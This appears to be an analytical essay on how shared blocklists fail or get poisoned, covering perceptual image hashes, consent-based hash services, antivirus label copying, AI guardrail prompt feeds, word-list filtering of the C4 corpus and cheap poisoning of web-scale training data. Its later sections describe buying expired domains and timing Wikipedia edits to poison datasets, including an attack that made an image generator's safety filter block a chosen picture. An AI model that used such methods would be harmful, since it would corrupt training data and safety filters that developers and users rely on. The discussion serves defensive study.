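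An attacker may not need to know how the hash function works. In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Targeted Black-Box Attacks on Perceptual Hash Algorithms*, Krylov, Rakhov and colleagues (2026) forced matches using only the function's output hashes. They tested PhotoDNA, PDQ, NeuralHash and the open-source function pHash on 30 pairs of images. Their attacks succeeded at least as often as earlier attacks of this type, with far fewer attempts and less visible change to the picture.

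Madden and colleagues had reached a more reassuring conclusion in 2024. They also worked without inside knowledge and tried to force matches in PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash using 100 photographs, but every attempt failed. However, they allowed at most 5,000 tries per image and only small changes to the picture, and they counted a match only if fewer than 10% of the bits differed. They cite earlier work that forced matches in PDQ every time, using about 600,000 tries, a 30% limit on differing bits and much more visible distortion.

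Much of the disagreement therefore stems from different assumptions about the attacker's resources and the platform's threshold. Hooda and colleagues allowed 29.5% of PDQ's bits to differ, so a system with that threshold could flag a forced match that failed Madden and colleagues' test. The limit on distortion is more realistic for an attack on a list, because a curator might reject a visibly damaged image. For PhotoDNA, though, the later results from Deryck and colleagues matter more, because an attacker no longer has to treat the function as a black box.

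The three functions also differed in how well they resisted evasion. In Madden and colleagues' tests, the most successful method against PhotoDNA altered 92% of images enough to escape a match. The most successful methods against NeuralHash and PDQ worked on 28% and 1% of images, respectively.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel instead studied false matches between unaltered photographs. Among 202,599 celebrity portraits, they found 12 pairs of different-looking pictures with identical NeuralHash values. With PhotoDNA, they found one pair of different pictures that matched at a strict threshold and 32 pairs at a looser one. Pictures without people produced no such matches. Apple reproduced all the NeuralHash results.

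In 2008, Microsoft, NCMEC and PhotoDNA's co-developer Hany Farid set a requirement that the technology should misclassify no more than one image in 50 billion. Among 202,599 portraits, which form about 20.5 billion pairs, one pair matched at the strict threshold. That rate is per pair, not per image, and a platform compares each upload with the entire list. If the list contained a million similar portraits, about one uploaded portrait in 20,000 would match by accident, or about one in 640 at the looser threshold. The first estimate rests on a single match, and real lists and uploads are more varied, so the true rates could be much lower. Even so, accidental matches are common enough that a reviewer who finds one has little reason to suspect a planted entry.

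### Lists that anyone can add to

StopNCII is a service for adults whose intimate images someone has shared or threatened to share. The British charity SWGfL developed it with Meta. The user selects a picture, the user's device computes the hash, and only the hash goes to StopNCII and its partner platforms. The service therefore works without anyone seeing the picture, whereas a curator of child abuse images sees each one before listing it. StopNCII asks for no name and doesn't require an email address.

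This design is sensible because few victims would want to send the pictures to a stranger. But StopNCII can't check whether the user is in the picture, or whether the picture is intimate. *Media Integrity and Authentication* also warns that someone could tamper with hashing software on a device so that it sends an incorrect hash. If that worked on a service like StopNCII, an attacker could add an entry without any image to match it.

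The check comes later, when someone uploads a matching picture. According to StopNCII's *FAQ*, the platform reviews that picture against its own policies, although another answer on the same page suggests that it removes every match. If someone submitted a politician's campaign portrait, a reviewer would see a clothed person and presumably leave it up. SWGfL says all partner platforms remove and block an image that meets the criteria, so a wrong decision could have wide effects.

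Reviewers can recognise nudity much more easily than a lack of consent. Suppose a harasser takes pictures that an adult performer published willingly and submits them to a list of images shared without consent. A reviewer would see an intimate image and nothing in it to show that the entry was false. The performer could lose work on several platforms at once and would have to persuade each one that the entry was false.

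Removing such an entry may also be difficult. The person who created a case can withdraw it with a case number and a PIN, but StopNCII can't recover either one and doesn't answer requests to remove hashes. A harasser is unlikely to withdraw the case, and platforms may keep acting on the hash even after a withdrawal. Each case can contain up to 20 hashes, but a user can open another case, so the limit does little to prevent flooding. StopNCII keeps IP addresses in its logs for up to 30 days, which might help it spot a crude attack.

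For videos, StopNCII uses MD5, a cryptographic hash that matches only identical files. A planted video entry would therefore affect little beyond exact copies of that file, but people who share real abuse can evade detection by trimming the clip.

NCMEC runs a similar service, Take It Down, for people who were under 18 in the picture. It also computes hashes on the user's device, so NCMEC doesn't see the image before adding the hash to its list. NCMEC tells users to submit from the device that took the picture and not to download or share images in order to submit them. An attacker could ignore that advice, so platforms again have to catch false entries when an image matches.

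### Removal notices in the United States

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law passed in 2025, is separate from NCMEC's service. Since May 2026, it has required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to look for identical copies. The request must include a signature, contact details, the image's location and a statement that the person believes in good faith that the image was published without consent.

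A notice gives the platform more to check than a StopNCII hash does, because it identifies the sender and a particular post. But the platform still can't tell from a picture whether the person in it consented, and it has only two days to investigate. If the platform then adds the image to its own bank to find copies, a false notice creates a false entry there too.

Before the law passed, critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that people would use it to suppress lawful images. The law has no specific penalty for false notices, and it protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith. Platforms therefore face little risk if they remove too much, but may break the law if they hesitate. The critics expected platforms to remove pictures without investigating or to rely on automatic filters.

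It is too early to tell how often this has happened. Public enforcement has focused on images that platforms fail to remove. In May 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims to complain if a platform had not acted within 48 hours. Those complaints can reveal platforms that ignore victims, but they won't measure how much lawful material platforms remove. Measuring that would require platforms to publish how many notices they rejected and how many removals they later reversed.

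### Ofcom's rules for hash lists

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has written rules for platforms that use lists they can't fully verify. In May 2026, it decided to recommend hash matching for intimate images to pornography sites, file-sharing services and services with more than 700,000 monthly British users, if the risk of intimate image abuse is high. The recommendation also covers large services at medium risk. According to its *Statement* (2026), Ofcom aims for these services to use a database at least as good as StopNCII's.

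Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), which went before Parliament in June, distinguish between verified and unverified hashes. A hash is verified if someone has judged the content to be intimate image abuse by the time its hash enters the database. Hashes that StopNCII users submit from their own devices would normally be unverified.

The first time an upload matches an unverified hash, the platform should review the picture. After that, it may remove matches automatically if it has enough confidence in the system, but it should still have people check an appropriate proportion of them. Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* suggests a larger proportion for unverified hashes.

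This should catch a campaign portrait that someone has submitted to StopNCII, because a reviewer would look at the first match. It offers less protection against the kind of altered image Hooda and colleagues studied. If the first match is the altered intimate image, the reviewer will correctly confirm it, and the platform may then automatically remove innocent pictures with similar hashes. If a curator has already judged the altered image, its hash counts as verified and doesn't need a first-match review.

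Platforms should also take reasonable steps to remove a hash from every database they use once they determine that it isn't of intimate image abuse. When a user's picture matches a perceptual hash but proves innocent, that is enough to remove the hash only if the platform reasonably believes the two hashes are identical. If they are only close, the software may have confused an innocent picture with a real abuse image, and deleting the entry would expose the victim again. But in Hooda and colleagues' attack, the photographs' hashes are also close to the planted ones without being identical. A platform could therefore clear many pictures of the same hotel room and still lack grounds for removing the entry, unless it had another reason to believe the entry was false.

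Counting the cleared pictures for each entry could provide that reason. An accidental match should rarely recur, while a planted hash might match dozens of photographs from the same place. Meta's appeals circuit breaker uses a similar count, but false matches on a shared list may be spread over many platforms, with only one or two on each, so the curator would have to collect the results from all of them.

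Under Ofcom's security rule, platforms should protect the database from unauthorised access and interference by anyone, including their own staff and contractors. This would make it harder for an employee to insert a hash directly, but it doesn't stop someone from submitting one through StopNCII's public form.

Platforms should review at least every six months whether they still have the right balance between finding abuse and avoiding false matches. They should consider what share of matches are false and how well their systems identify those errors. They must keep a written record of their decisions, but the measure doesn't require them to publish it.

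## Antivirus vendors that copied each other's detections

Antivirus companies can check a rival's verdict before adopting it because they exchange the suspicious files themselves, whereas platforms that receive secret hash lists can't look at the images behind them. But checking takes time, and experiments from 2009 onwards suggest that some antivirus companies skipped it. One company's false label could then appear in many products and look like agreement among many experts.

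### How one verdict becomes evidence for another

Much of the exchange runs through VirusTotal, a scanning website that now belongs to Google. VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) describes the site's original arrangement in 2004, under which anyone could submit a suspicious file and see the results from several antivirus scanners, and the antivirus companies received new malware samples in return. By 2016 the site was receiving about 1.2 million files a day and checking them with some 60 scanners, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google shakes up antivirus industry*. Companies also swap samples directly and license each other's scanning engines.

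An antivirus company that receives far more files than its staff can examine may use software to count how many rivals have flagged each one. If the software also flags a file, that verdict appears in the file's next VirusTotal report, where another company's software may count it.

Product tests gave companies another reason to copy. *On the way to better testing*, a post on Kaspersky Lab's research blog Securelist, explains that some tests used hundreds of thousands of files. Testers could verify only some of these and classified the rest partly by other scanners' results. A product could therefore lose points for correctly ignoring a harmless file that its competitors had flagged.

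### The 2010 demonstration

A German computer magazine tested how widely a false verdict would spread among antivirus scanners. It created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky Lab to flag it and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners were flagging the file.

Kaspersky Lab then repeated the experiment with more files and presented the results to journalists in Moscow in January 2010. It created 20 harmless files, added false detections for ten of them and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal several times. After ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging the ten files.

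The maximum of 14 companies makes the copying look more uniform than it was. ESET, a rival that wasn't among the 14, pointed out in WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) that several companies had flagged only one or two of the files. At least one had called them only "suspicious", and only in its online scanner. Kaspersky Lab also acknowledged that some detections probably came from aggressive heuristics, general rules that flag unfamiliar files with suspicious features. Results for the ten files without a false detection could have shown how many detections came from heuristics, which should have flagged some of those files too, but Securelist doesn't give them.

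The false labels may also have affected other files. ESET cited a press report that at least two products later flagged a "hello world" program made with the same programming tools. ESET suspected that someone had turned the ten false detections into a general rule.

Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, ran a similar test without planting any label. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company sent a testing laboratory two slightly modified files and said they were harmless. Seven products flagged them anyway, and a week later half of the products did. Sharov blamed copying, which plausibly explains the later detections, but two files are too few to rule out similar heuristics in several products.

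Kaspersky Lab and ESET soon published a joint statement, *Cascading false positives*, on Securelist. They agreed that running several scanners is a useful first step in an analysis but can't replace checking the file.

### Ten verdicts with the weight of one

Suppose 100 of 10,000 files are malicious. One company examines all the files and flags 90 of the malicious ones and 99 (1%) of the harmless ones. Nine other companies copy its verdicts.

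| Who flagged the file | Malicious files | Harmless files | Share that is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| One company and nine that copied it | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| Two companies that each examined the file | 81 | about 1 | about 1% |

A file with ten verdicts against it is still more likely to be harmless than malicious, because nine of the verdicts are copies and add no information. If a second company examines the files itself, with the same accuracy and unrelated mistakes, it clears all but about one of the 99 harmless files. Two independent verdicts are therefore much stronger evidence than one verdict copied nine times.

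Ten antivirus companies working independently would often disagree. If each caught 90% of malicious files, all ten would flag only about 35 out of 100. If ten products always give the same answer, they are probably sharing a source.

### How far the verdicts depend on each other

Some of the shared sources are public knowledge. *MalDICT* (2023), which presents collections of labelled malware, identifies 11 antivirus products that use the BitDefender engine to varying degrees, often alongside their own technology. A mistake in that engine could therefore trigger a rule that blocks a file once ten products agree. *ClarAVy* (2025), a tool that works out malware names from antivirus results, counts related products as a single vote when they give the same answer, but it can only do this for relationships that someone has discovered.

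Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2022), in *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time*, looked for undiscovered direct links between antivirus engines, such as copying, a shared owner or a licensed engine, in 25 million VirusTotal reports from 2006 to 2016. For each pair of 93 engines, they calculated how often both gave the same verdict on a file, then estimated how much of this agreement could come from direct links. These links accounted for about 61% of the agreement, and the rest remained unexplained. The links also became more widespread over the decade, which the researchers think may reflect more sharing of threat data.

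Two accurate engines will agree on most files even if their makers never exchange anything. The method can't fully separate this agreement from copying, so the 61% figure doesn't mean that companies copied 61% of their verdicts.

Timing provides better evidence of influence. For *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues had 65 engines rescan 14,423 files every day for more than a year. Some groups of engines had very similar verdict histories, and some engines tended to change their verdicts after others did. Joyce and colleagues cite this as proof that copying is widespread, but Zhu and colleagues note that two engines may both follow an outside blacklist, with one reacting more slowly. Either way, they recommend treating closely related engines as "redundant votes" and giving them less weight.

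False verdicts can also reach training data, because researchers use VirusTotal to label the files they study. In 50 of the 115 academic papers that Zhu and colleagues surveyed, researchers counted a file as malicious if even one engine flagged it, so a single false detection could mislabel a file even if no other vendor copied it.

Low agreement between scanners doesn't guarantee good verdicts either. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compares three scanners on 67,453 skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents. Of the 35,600 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one and 1.3% by all three. The scanners clearly aren't copying each other, but they look for different things. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills that the registry had judged malicious, while SkillSpector, which reports broader risks, flagged 6.8%. A rule requiring all three to agree would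 therefore miss most of the malicious skills.

### Files altered to look malicious

In the 2010 demonstration, an antivirus company deliberately entered false labels. An outsider can't enter labels, but can alter a harmless file until a company's own software mislabels it.

*Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) reports that on 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began to treat a Brother printer installer, an Epson program and a file utility as malware. The error affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft corrected it within eight hours. Microsoft found that someone had sent its automated systems hundreds of altered copies of harmless files on 6 March. The systems classified the copies as malicious and produced detections that also matched the genuine software.

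Batchelder and Jia gave more details in a conference talk, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (2013). They counted about 300 altered files in the first wave and about 2,000 junk files in a second wave that began in late April. Many companies shared these files with each other and added detections for them. One of Microsoft's partners had copied a Microsoft detection and made the same mistake. Two of the files reached the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that rates antivirus products, so companies had a reason to detect files that had never been a threat to anyone.

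Other companies had similar experiences. Avast found altered network drivers in several language versions. AVG's former technology chief, Yuval Ben-Itzhak, recalled about four waves of bad samples a year over roughly four years, ending in early 2013.

Kaspersky Lab said it was a victim too. According to Eugene Kaspersky's *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* (2015), the company had received several dozen altered copies of the Steam gaming program, the Chinese messaging program QQ and a game centre from the Russian company Mail.ru, and its systems stored them as malicious. The false alarms started in November 2012, when the programs' owners released updates that resembled the stored copies. A bad entry can therefore sit in a database for months without doing visible harm, and a test on the day it arrives may not reveal it.

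### The allegations against Kaspersky Lab

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two anonymous former Kaspersky Lab employees had accused the company of secretly tricking competitors into blocking harmless files for more than ten years, most actively between 2009 and 2013. The alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast. The former employees said co-founder Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller rivals he thought were copying his software. They said researchers spent weeks or months studying competitors' products to learn how to fool them, but declined to describe any specific attack in detail.

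Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It said it had run only one experiment, in 2010, using files nobody needed, and had made that experiment public. Eugene Kaspersky said the story mixed facts with "a generous amount of pure fiction".

Two weeks later, Reuters described 2009 emails that it attributed to Eugene Kaspersky. In them, he discussed "rubbing out" AVG and said the same method had worked against a competitor in China in 2002 and 2003. Kaspersky Lab replied that the emails "may not be legitimate" and that Reuters had taken supposed statements out of context. Even if genuine, the emails don't confirm that anyone attacked AVG, as Reuters acknowledged.

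Nobody has publicly established who altered the files. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the printer incident, and Microsoft's Dennis Batchelder had told staff not to look for the culprit. Antivirus companies discussed the attacks at a private meeting in Berlin in October 2013 but did not identify anyone responsible. Some participants suspected another antivirus company, while others thought malware writers might be studying how the products worked. Avast's chief operating officer also suspected malware writers. Sharov, whose company competes with Kaspersky Lab, doubted the allegations.

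The attacks are well documented, since several companies described them independently and Microsoft published its findings. The case against Kaspersky Lab is much weaker because it depends on anonymous accounts and disputed emails. The company's own losses in 2012 don't show whether it was responsible, because it could have been both a victim and an attacker.

### Changing what counts as evidence

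Microsoft changed its systems without waiting to find out who was responsible. It stopped its automation from giving "credit" for other companies' detections and began asking companies that shared samples where they had found them. It also made its software recognise altered harmless files and narrowed what detections based on them would match. AVG set up filters for bad samples. By 2015, security executives told Reuters that false detections had become much less of a problem, partly because companies were less willing to accept a competitor's verdict.

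In May 2016, VirusTotal changed its rules to require antivirus companies to add their own scanner to its public site if they wanted other scanners' results through its data service. New scanners also needed a certification or independent reviews that followed the industry's testing standards. The change came after complaints about free riders. Infosecurity Magazine's *VirusTotal Changes T&Cs to Stop Abuses* cites a claim by the security company Trend Micro that some small firms used VirusTotal's data in place of their own detections.

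These rules make it harder for a company to take verdicts without contributing any. They don't make the contributions independent, because a company could join the public site and still copy. They also wouldn't have stopped the 2013 attacks, in which the altered files came from outside and the companies that mislabelled them had their own scanners.

### Shared feeds for AI guardrails

Developers of AI guardrails have started to exchange examples of jailbreaks and prompt injections in much the same way. As late as September 2025, *BinaryShield* (2025) reported that its researchers knew of no practical way to share such data without exposing users' prompts. It proposed that an organisation's services exchange fingerprints of attacks instead. This protects privacy, but as with secret hash lists, the recipient can't check what an entry stands for.

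Other projects share readable entries. The open-source project Nova Hunting publishes detection rules and connects them to PromptIntel, a public catalogue of hostile prompts. 0DIN sells a feed with signatures (patterns that identify known jailbreaks) that customers can use to check live traffic.

The security software company Filigran offers a connector that imports PromptIntel's entries into another security platform. For each prompt, the connector stores the text and creates an indicator that matches it exactly. If the catalogue has a Nova rule for the prompt, the connector creates a second indicator from that rule. An exact-text indicator from a wrong entry would do little damage, but a badly written rule could match many harmless prompts. An analyst who sees both indicators might also mistake them for separate evidence, although they come from the same catalogue entry.

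There is little public documentation of how these feeds add and remove entries. 0DIN advertises "verified vulnerability evidence", which suggests that someone checks the findings, but this doesn't explain how a signature that blocks harmless prompts would be removed. According to Nova Hunting's overview, each repository defines its own scope and its own process for reporting security problems. The overview gives no common criteria for accepting or retiring detection rules.

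*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a cryptographically signed feed for the open-source detector prompt-shield. The signatures confirm who published the feed, but they would not have helped in 2010, when the false detections came from Kaspersky Lab itself. The paper's threat model excludes supply-chain attacks, so its tests don't cover a publisher that sends out a bad entry.

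A guardrail operator who wants independent confirmation would need to know where each entry first came from. Suppose two guardrails import PromptIntel, and the catalogue wrongly lists a teacher's request for examples of scam emails. An operator who blocks a prompt only when both guardrails agree would still block the request. Even after the catalogue's editors delete the entry, copies may remain in both guardrails.

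## Public word and web-address blocklists, and the systems that copy them

People who copy a public blocklist often use it for something its writers never had in mind, whereas the antivirus companies that copied each other's verdicts were all trying to determine whether a file was malicious. Anyone can read a public blocklist and spot a bad entry, but nobody may be responsible for fixing it.

### A word list for a picture library

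The stock photo company Shutterstock put its "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words" on the code-sharing site GitHub in March 2012. It used the list to keep those words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. According to the introduction reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, the test for an entry was "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" Shutterstock admitted that the answer was subjective and varied between cultures and languages.

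For that purpose, "sex" is a sensible entry. A teacher looking for pictures for a sex education class won't see the word suggested but can still type it in full.

Shutterstock invited everyone to add words, especially in languages other than English, and the list now comes in 28 versions, including one in Klingon. Contributors propose changes on GitHub, and a maintainer has to accept them. Ecosyste.ms' *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words issue stats* counts 99 proposals from 72 people. The maintainers accepted 18 of the proposals, including none of the eight from the most recent year, and took almost two years on average to close a proposal. A February 2022 proposal to add racial slurs from other lists is still open on the page of LDNOOBW, the GitHub account that holds the list.

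The maintainers accept so little that an attacker would have trouble adding a word. But someone who wants to remove a bad entry faces the same wait, and the list has meanwhile spread far beyond Shutterstock. By March 2025, GitHub users had copied the project 673 times. Programmers have used the list to screen poll answers and check place names on OpenStreetMap. IFTAS, which publishes resources for online moderators, links to it with a warning about word filters in any language.

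*LDNOOBW V2* combines the original list, which the V2 developers consider abandoned, with many others they found online. It has more than 50,000 words in 75 languages, and the developers have asked native speakers to review them. Anyone who got a word into one of the source lists before the merger may therefore have it in the new list too.

### How the list came to filter C4

Researchers at Google used Shutterstock's list to build C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a collection of English web pages for training language models. They started with the April 2019 snapshot from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies a large part of the public web. Shutterstock had used the list to filter search suggestions. Among other filters, the researchers removed every page that contained even one of its words.

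*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gave one of the first detailed accounts of what this filtering removed from C4. By then, Google had trained T5 and the Switch Transformer, two of the largest English language models of the time, on the dataset.

Dodge and colleagues also published a version of C4 made without the word filter. It has 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens, compared with 365 million and 156 billion in the filtered version. The filter therefore removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens, because the pages it removed averaged about 1,400 tokens and those it kept about 430.

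Long pages are more likely to be removed because each extra word is another chance of a match. The table compares C4's rule with one that removes a page only if more than 0.5% of its words are on the list. It assumes that one word in 10,000 is on the list and that listed words appear at random.

| Words on the page | Chance that C4's rule removes it | Listed words needed under the 0.5% rule |
|---|---|---|
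| 100 | 1% | 1 |
| 400 | 4% | 3 |
| 1,400 | 13% | 8 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 51 |

C4's rule is likely to remove a long medical guide or court judgment because of a single listed word. The percentage rule is much less likely to remove long texts, but one listed word is still enough to remove a very short one.

### Whose text the filter removed

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by subject. Only 16 of the groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, health, law and politics.

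They then looked for 22 kinds of reference to people's gender, sexual orientation, race or religion, and compared how often each appeared on removed pages with how often it would appear by chance. References to sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "heterosexual", had the strongest link with removal. The researchers read 50 of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

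The differences between dialects were larger. Nobody can reliably tell who wrote a web page, so the researchers used software that estimates which variety of English a text most resembles.

| Variety of English | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The software was trained on 60 million tweets and US census data, so it may misclassify longer and more formal writing, but its errors would have to be very lopsided to explain a sevenfold difference. One likely cause is that the list includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed and use without offence among themselves. A filter that looks only for the word doesn't account for who is using it or how.

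The filter removed 42% of the pages in African American English, which were already rare. That was about 185,000 pages, and the roughly 255,000 left made up only 0.07% of C4.

Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on such data to work less well for the people whose writing is missing, although they didn't test this. Guardrails trained on generated examples could inherit the same gap. The filter can also miss hateful text, since people can write it without using any listed word. The researchers recommend against using word blocklists to build web datasets.

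All of this happened without an attacker. Shutterstock chose words for a reasonable purpose, and Google's researchers wanted to keep offensive pages out of their data. An obvious way to deliberately remove African American English from C4 would have been to add common words from the dialect to the list, and the result would have looked much the same.

### Is the list still in use?

Some developers still use Shutterstock's list in 2026, usually with a gentler rule. *From Data to Device* (Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues, 2026) used the list's German and English versions to filter German web pages for a small language model. It removed a page only if listed words made up more than 0.5% of the text, to spare pages with an isolated swear word. In one snapshot of the web, this step removed 33,421 of about 3.7 million pages, or 0.9%.

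Other projects have kept the idea but changed the list or the rule. *Krikri* (2025), which describes a Greek language model, reports using a separate list of Greek words and removing only texts with several matches. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), which describes a French project, reports C4-style filtering that removed documents with "toxic words", but doesn't name the list. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) used Shutterstock's words only as search terms for finding harmful text in a model's training data. This is much safer, because a person can check a match before anyone deletes anything.

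C4's original word filter still gives odd results. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports tests of several data pipelines on text that could spoil AI training. In one test collection, C4's word list rejected about half the pages because they discussed sexual selection, the part of evolutionary theory that deals with competition for mates. Rejecting those pages did no harm because they were unsuitable for training, but the list could also reject biology course material that uses the same vocabulary.

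The largest developers' practices are much harder to determine. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets. They found no description of filtering for harmful content in the reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, among others, and concluded that disclosure had become rarer.

They also tested Shutterstock's list on web pages from 2024, removing single sentences instead of whole pages. It deleted 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries and related minorities, it deleted 3% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men. Mentions of women were therefore almost twice as likely to be deleted in both groups, though part of the gap reflects what the list is for, since pornographic actors were the largest occupation among the Western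 women whose mentions were deleted.

### Lists of web addresses

Many developers now filter by web address before they look at the text. A common source is UT1, a set of blocklists that schools use to control internet access, hosted by Toulouse Capitole University. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), Fabrice Prigent updates it two or three times a week with entries from people and software. The adult section alone had about 3.7 million entries.

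Nobody could check that many entries by hand, and some developers apply the lists very strictly. The pipeline described in *FLUX* (2026) rejects a page before examining it if the website appears in any UT1 category. UT1 has a category for blogs, so if the developers used every category, they would have rejected every site listed there.

UT1's entries can also reach a project through someone else's dataset. The Lucie developers used RedPajama, a collection that already had tags based on UT1. If Prigent corrects an entry, the tag in RedPajama stays wrong until someone recomputes it. The filter in *Olmo 3* (2025) likewise relied on lists of banned web-address words from two earlier projects, FineWeb and RefinedWeb. It removed roughly 1% of a pool of 252.6 billion documents, or about 2.5 billion. If even one in 1,000 of those removals were wrong, 2.5 million documents would have been removed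 by mistake.

### The Wikipedia page that Britain blocked

One entry on a web-address blocklist caused trouble for much of Britain in December 2008. The Internet Watch Foundation, which now also supplies hashes of child abuse images, kept the list, and most British internet providers blocked the addresses on it. On 5 December the foundation added Wikipedia's article about *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 album by the rock band Scorpions. The original cover showed a naked ten-year-old girl, and the foundation judged the picture potentially illegal.

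Providers that used the list covered the great majority of British connections (98.6% in 2009). Many of them filtered in two steps to save computing power. If a website had any listed page, the provider sent all requests for that site through a few filtering servers, which compared the full address with the list. One entry therefore sent all of these providers' Wikipedia traffic through those servers.

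Huge numbers of British readers now appeared to Wikipedia's volunteers to share a handful of internet addresses. The volunteers normally stop vandals by blocking their addresses, but blocking one vandal would now shut out everyone who used the same provider. They ended up preventing many British users from editing without an account, all because of a blocklist entry meant for one picture.

The list contained the addresses of the article and of the page describing the image, but not the address of the image file. Readers lost the text about the album, while the picture stayed available. The publicity also led many more people to look for the picture.

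The foundation reversed its decision on 9 December, after Wikipedia's operator objected. It still considered the image potentially illegal, but took into account the image's context, age and wide availability. It also acknowledged that its intervention had the opposite of the intended effect.

The correction took four days, which was quick compared with the time it took to correct the police cartoon in Meta's image bank. Wikipedia was famous, its volunteers noticed the strange traffic, and the providers all took updates from one source, so the correction could spread as easily as the error had. The owner of a small website might not have known that their site was listed.

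### Keywords that cost newspapers money

Advertisers use keyword lists to keep their advertisements away from upsetting stories. Early in 2020, many blocked the word "coronavirus", and the software withheld their advertisements from news articles that contained it. Readers could still see the articles, but newspapers earned less from them.

"Coronavirus" was a rare word when the first advertisers blocked it, but it soon appeared in a large share of all news, including advice on avoiding infection and stories about volunteers. In spring 2020, Newsworks, the marketing body for Britain's national newspapers, estimated that the papers would lose £50 million in online advertising if the pandemic lasted another three months. The exact sum is uncertain because it was a forecast and Newsworks represents the newspapers. Still, the case shows that an entry can come to block far more pages without anyone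 editing the list.

Newspapers generally couldn't see these lists. GitHub also hid the blocklist in its coding assistant Copilot, storing the 1,170 words as hashes. NYU's *Banned* describes computer scientist Brendan Dolan-Gavitt's investigation of the list, which included "Israel", "Palestine" and "liberal". He thought some entries were there more to avoid embarrassment than to protect users. Hashing hides words much less effectively than it hides photographs, because anyone can hash a dictionary and look for matches in the list.

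### When the content changes after the review

If an operator reviews a public list once and then lets software download it from the same address every day, nobody has reviewed the later versions, and whoever controls the address can change what it returns. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured how cheaply an outsider could exploit this problem in image datasets.

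Large image datasets are often just lists of web addresses with captions. The publisher collects the list once, and each user later downloads the pictures from the original websites. Some of the owners let their domain names expire, and anyone can then buy those names and put different pictures at the old addresses. Inspecting the list won't reveal the replacements, because the addresses and captions stay the same.

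Carlini and colleagues could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images, by buying expired domains for $60 a year. For $1,000, they could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets they studied. Collecting the list of images for COYO-700M took almost a year, so on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

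The researchers bought some of these domains and counted visitors without serving any pictures. In six months, they saw more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

The researchers tested the effect on their own copy of the data, trying to make a safety filter for the image generator Stable Diffusion block a particular picture. An attacker who buys a domain can't change the captions, but can choose domains whose pictures already have suitable ones. The researchers picked captions of images labelled unsafe and swapped in 1,000 poisoned pictures, 0.00025% of the dataset. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

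Attackers can also poison Wikipedia data by timing their edits. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but AI developers train on snapshots of the site, which keep any vandalism present when the software copied the article. English Wikipedia's snapshots began on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when most articles would be copied, to within about 30 minutes. About 32% of reversals took more than an hour, so a well-timed edit had a fair chance of ending up in the snapshot.

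The researchers estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. They acknowledge that blocks on suspicious accounts would make such numbers unlikely in practice. However, an attacker targeting one subject wouldn't need thousands of articles.

A search of two datasets found no sign that anyone had used the expired-domain method. Only one domain had both a new owner and changed pictures, and it was showing advertisements. The search was limited, so it doesn't rule out very small attacks or attacks on other datasets.

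A blocklist can also block a harmless site after a domain changes hands. If a charity buys a pornography site's expired domain, the domain may still be listed in UT1, so school networks that use the list would block the charity's site, and AI training sets filtered with it would exclude the site.

### Fixed versions and checksums

The simplest protection is to review one version of a list and keep using it. Users can do this with Shutterstock's list because GitHub stores every past version under its own identifier. Programmers can also get the list as a package with version numbers; Pkg Stats' *naughty-words* lists version 1.2.0. But users have to record which version they chose. Gold and colleagues link to the list's main page on GitHub, so a reader who follows the link later may get different words. Recording the date matters even more for UT1, which changes several times a week.

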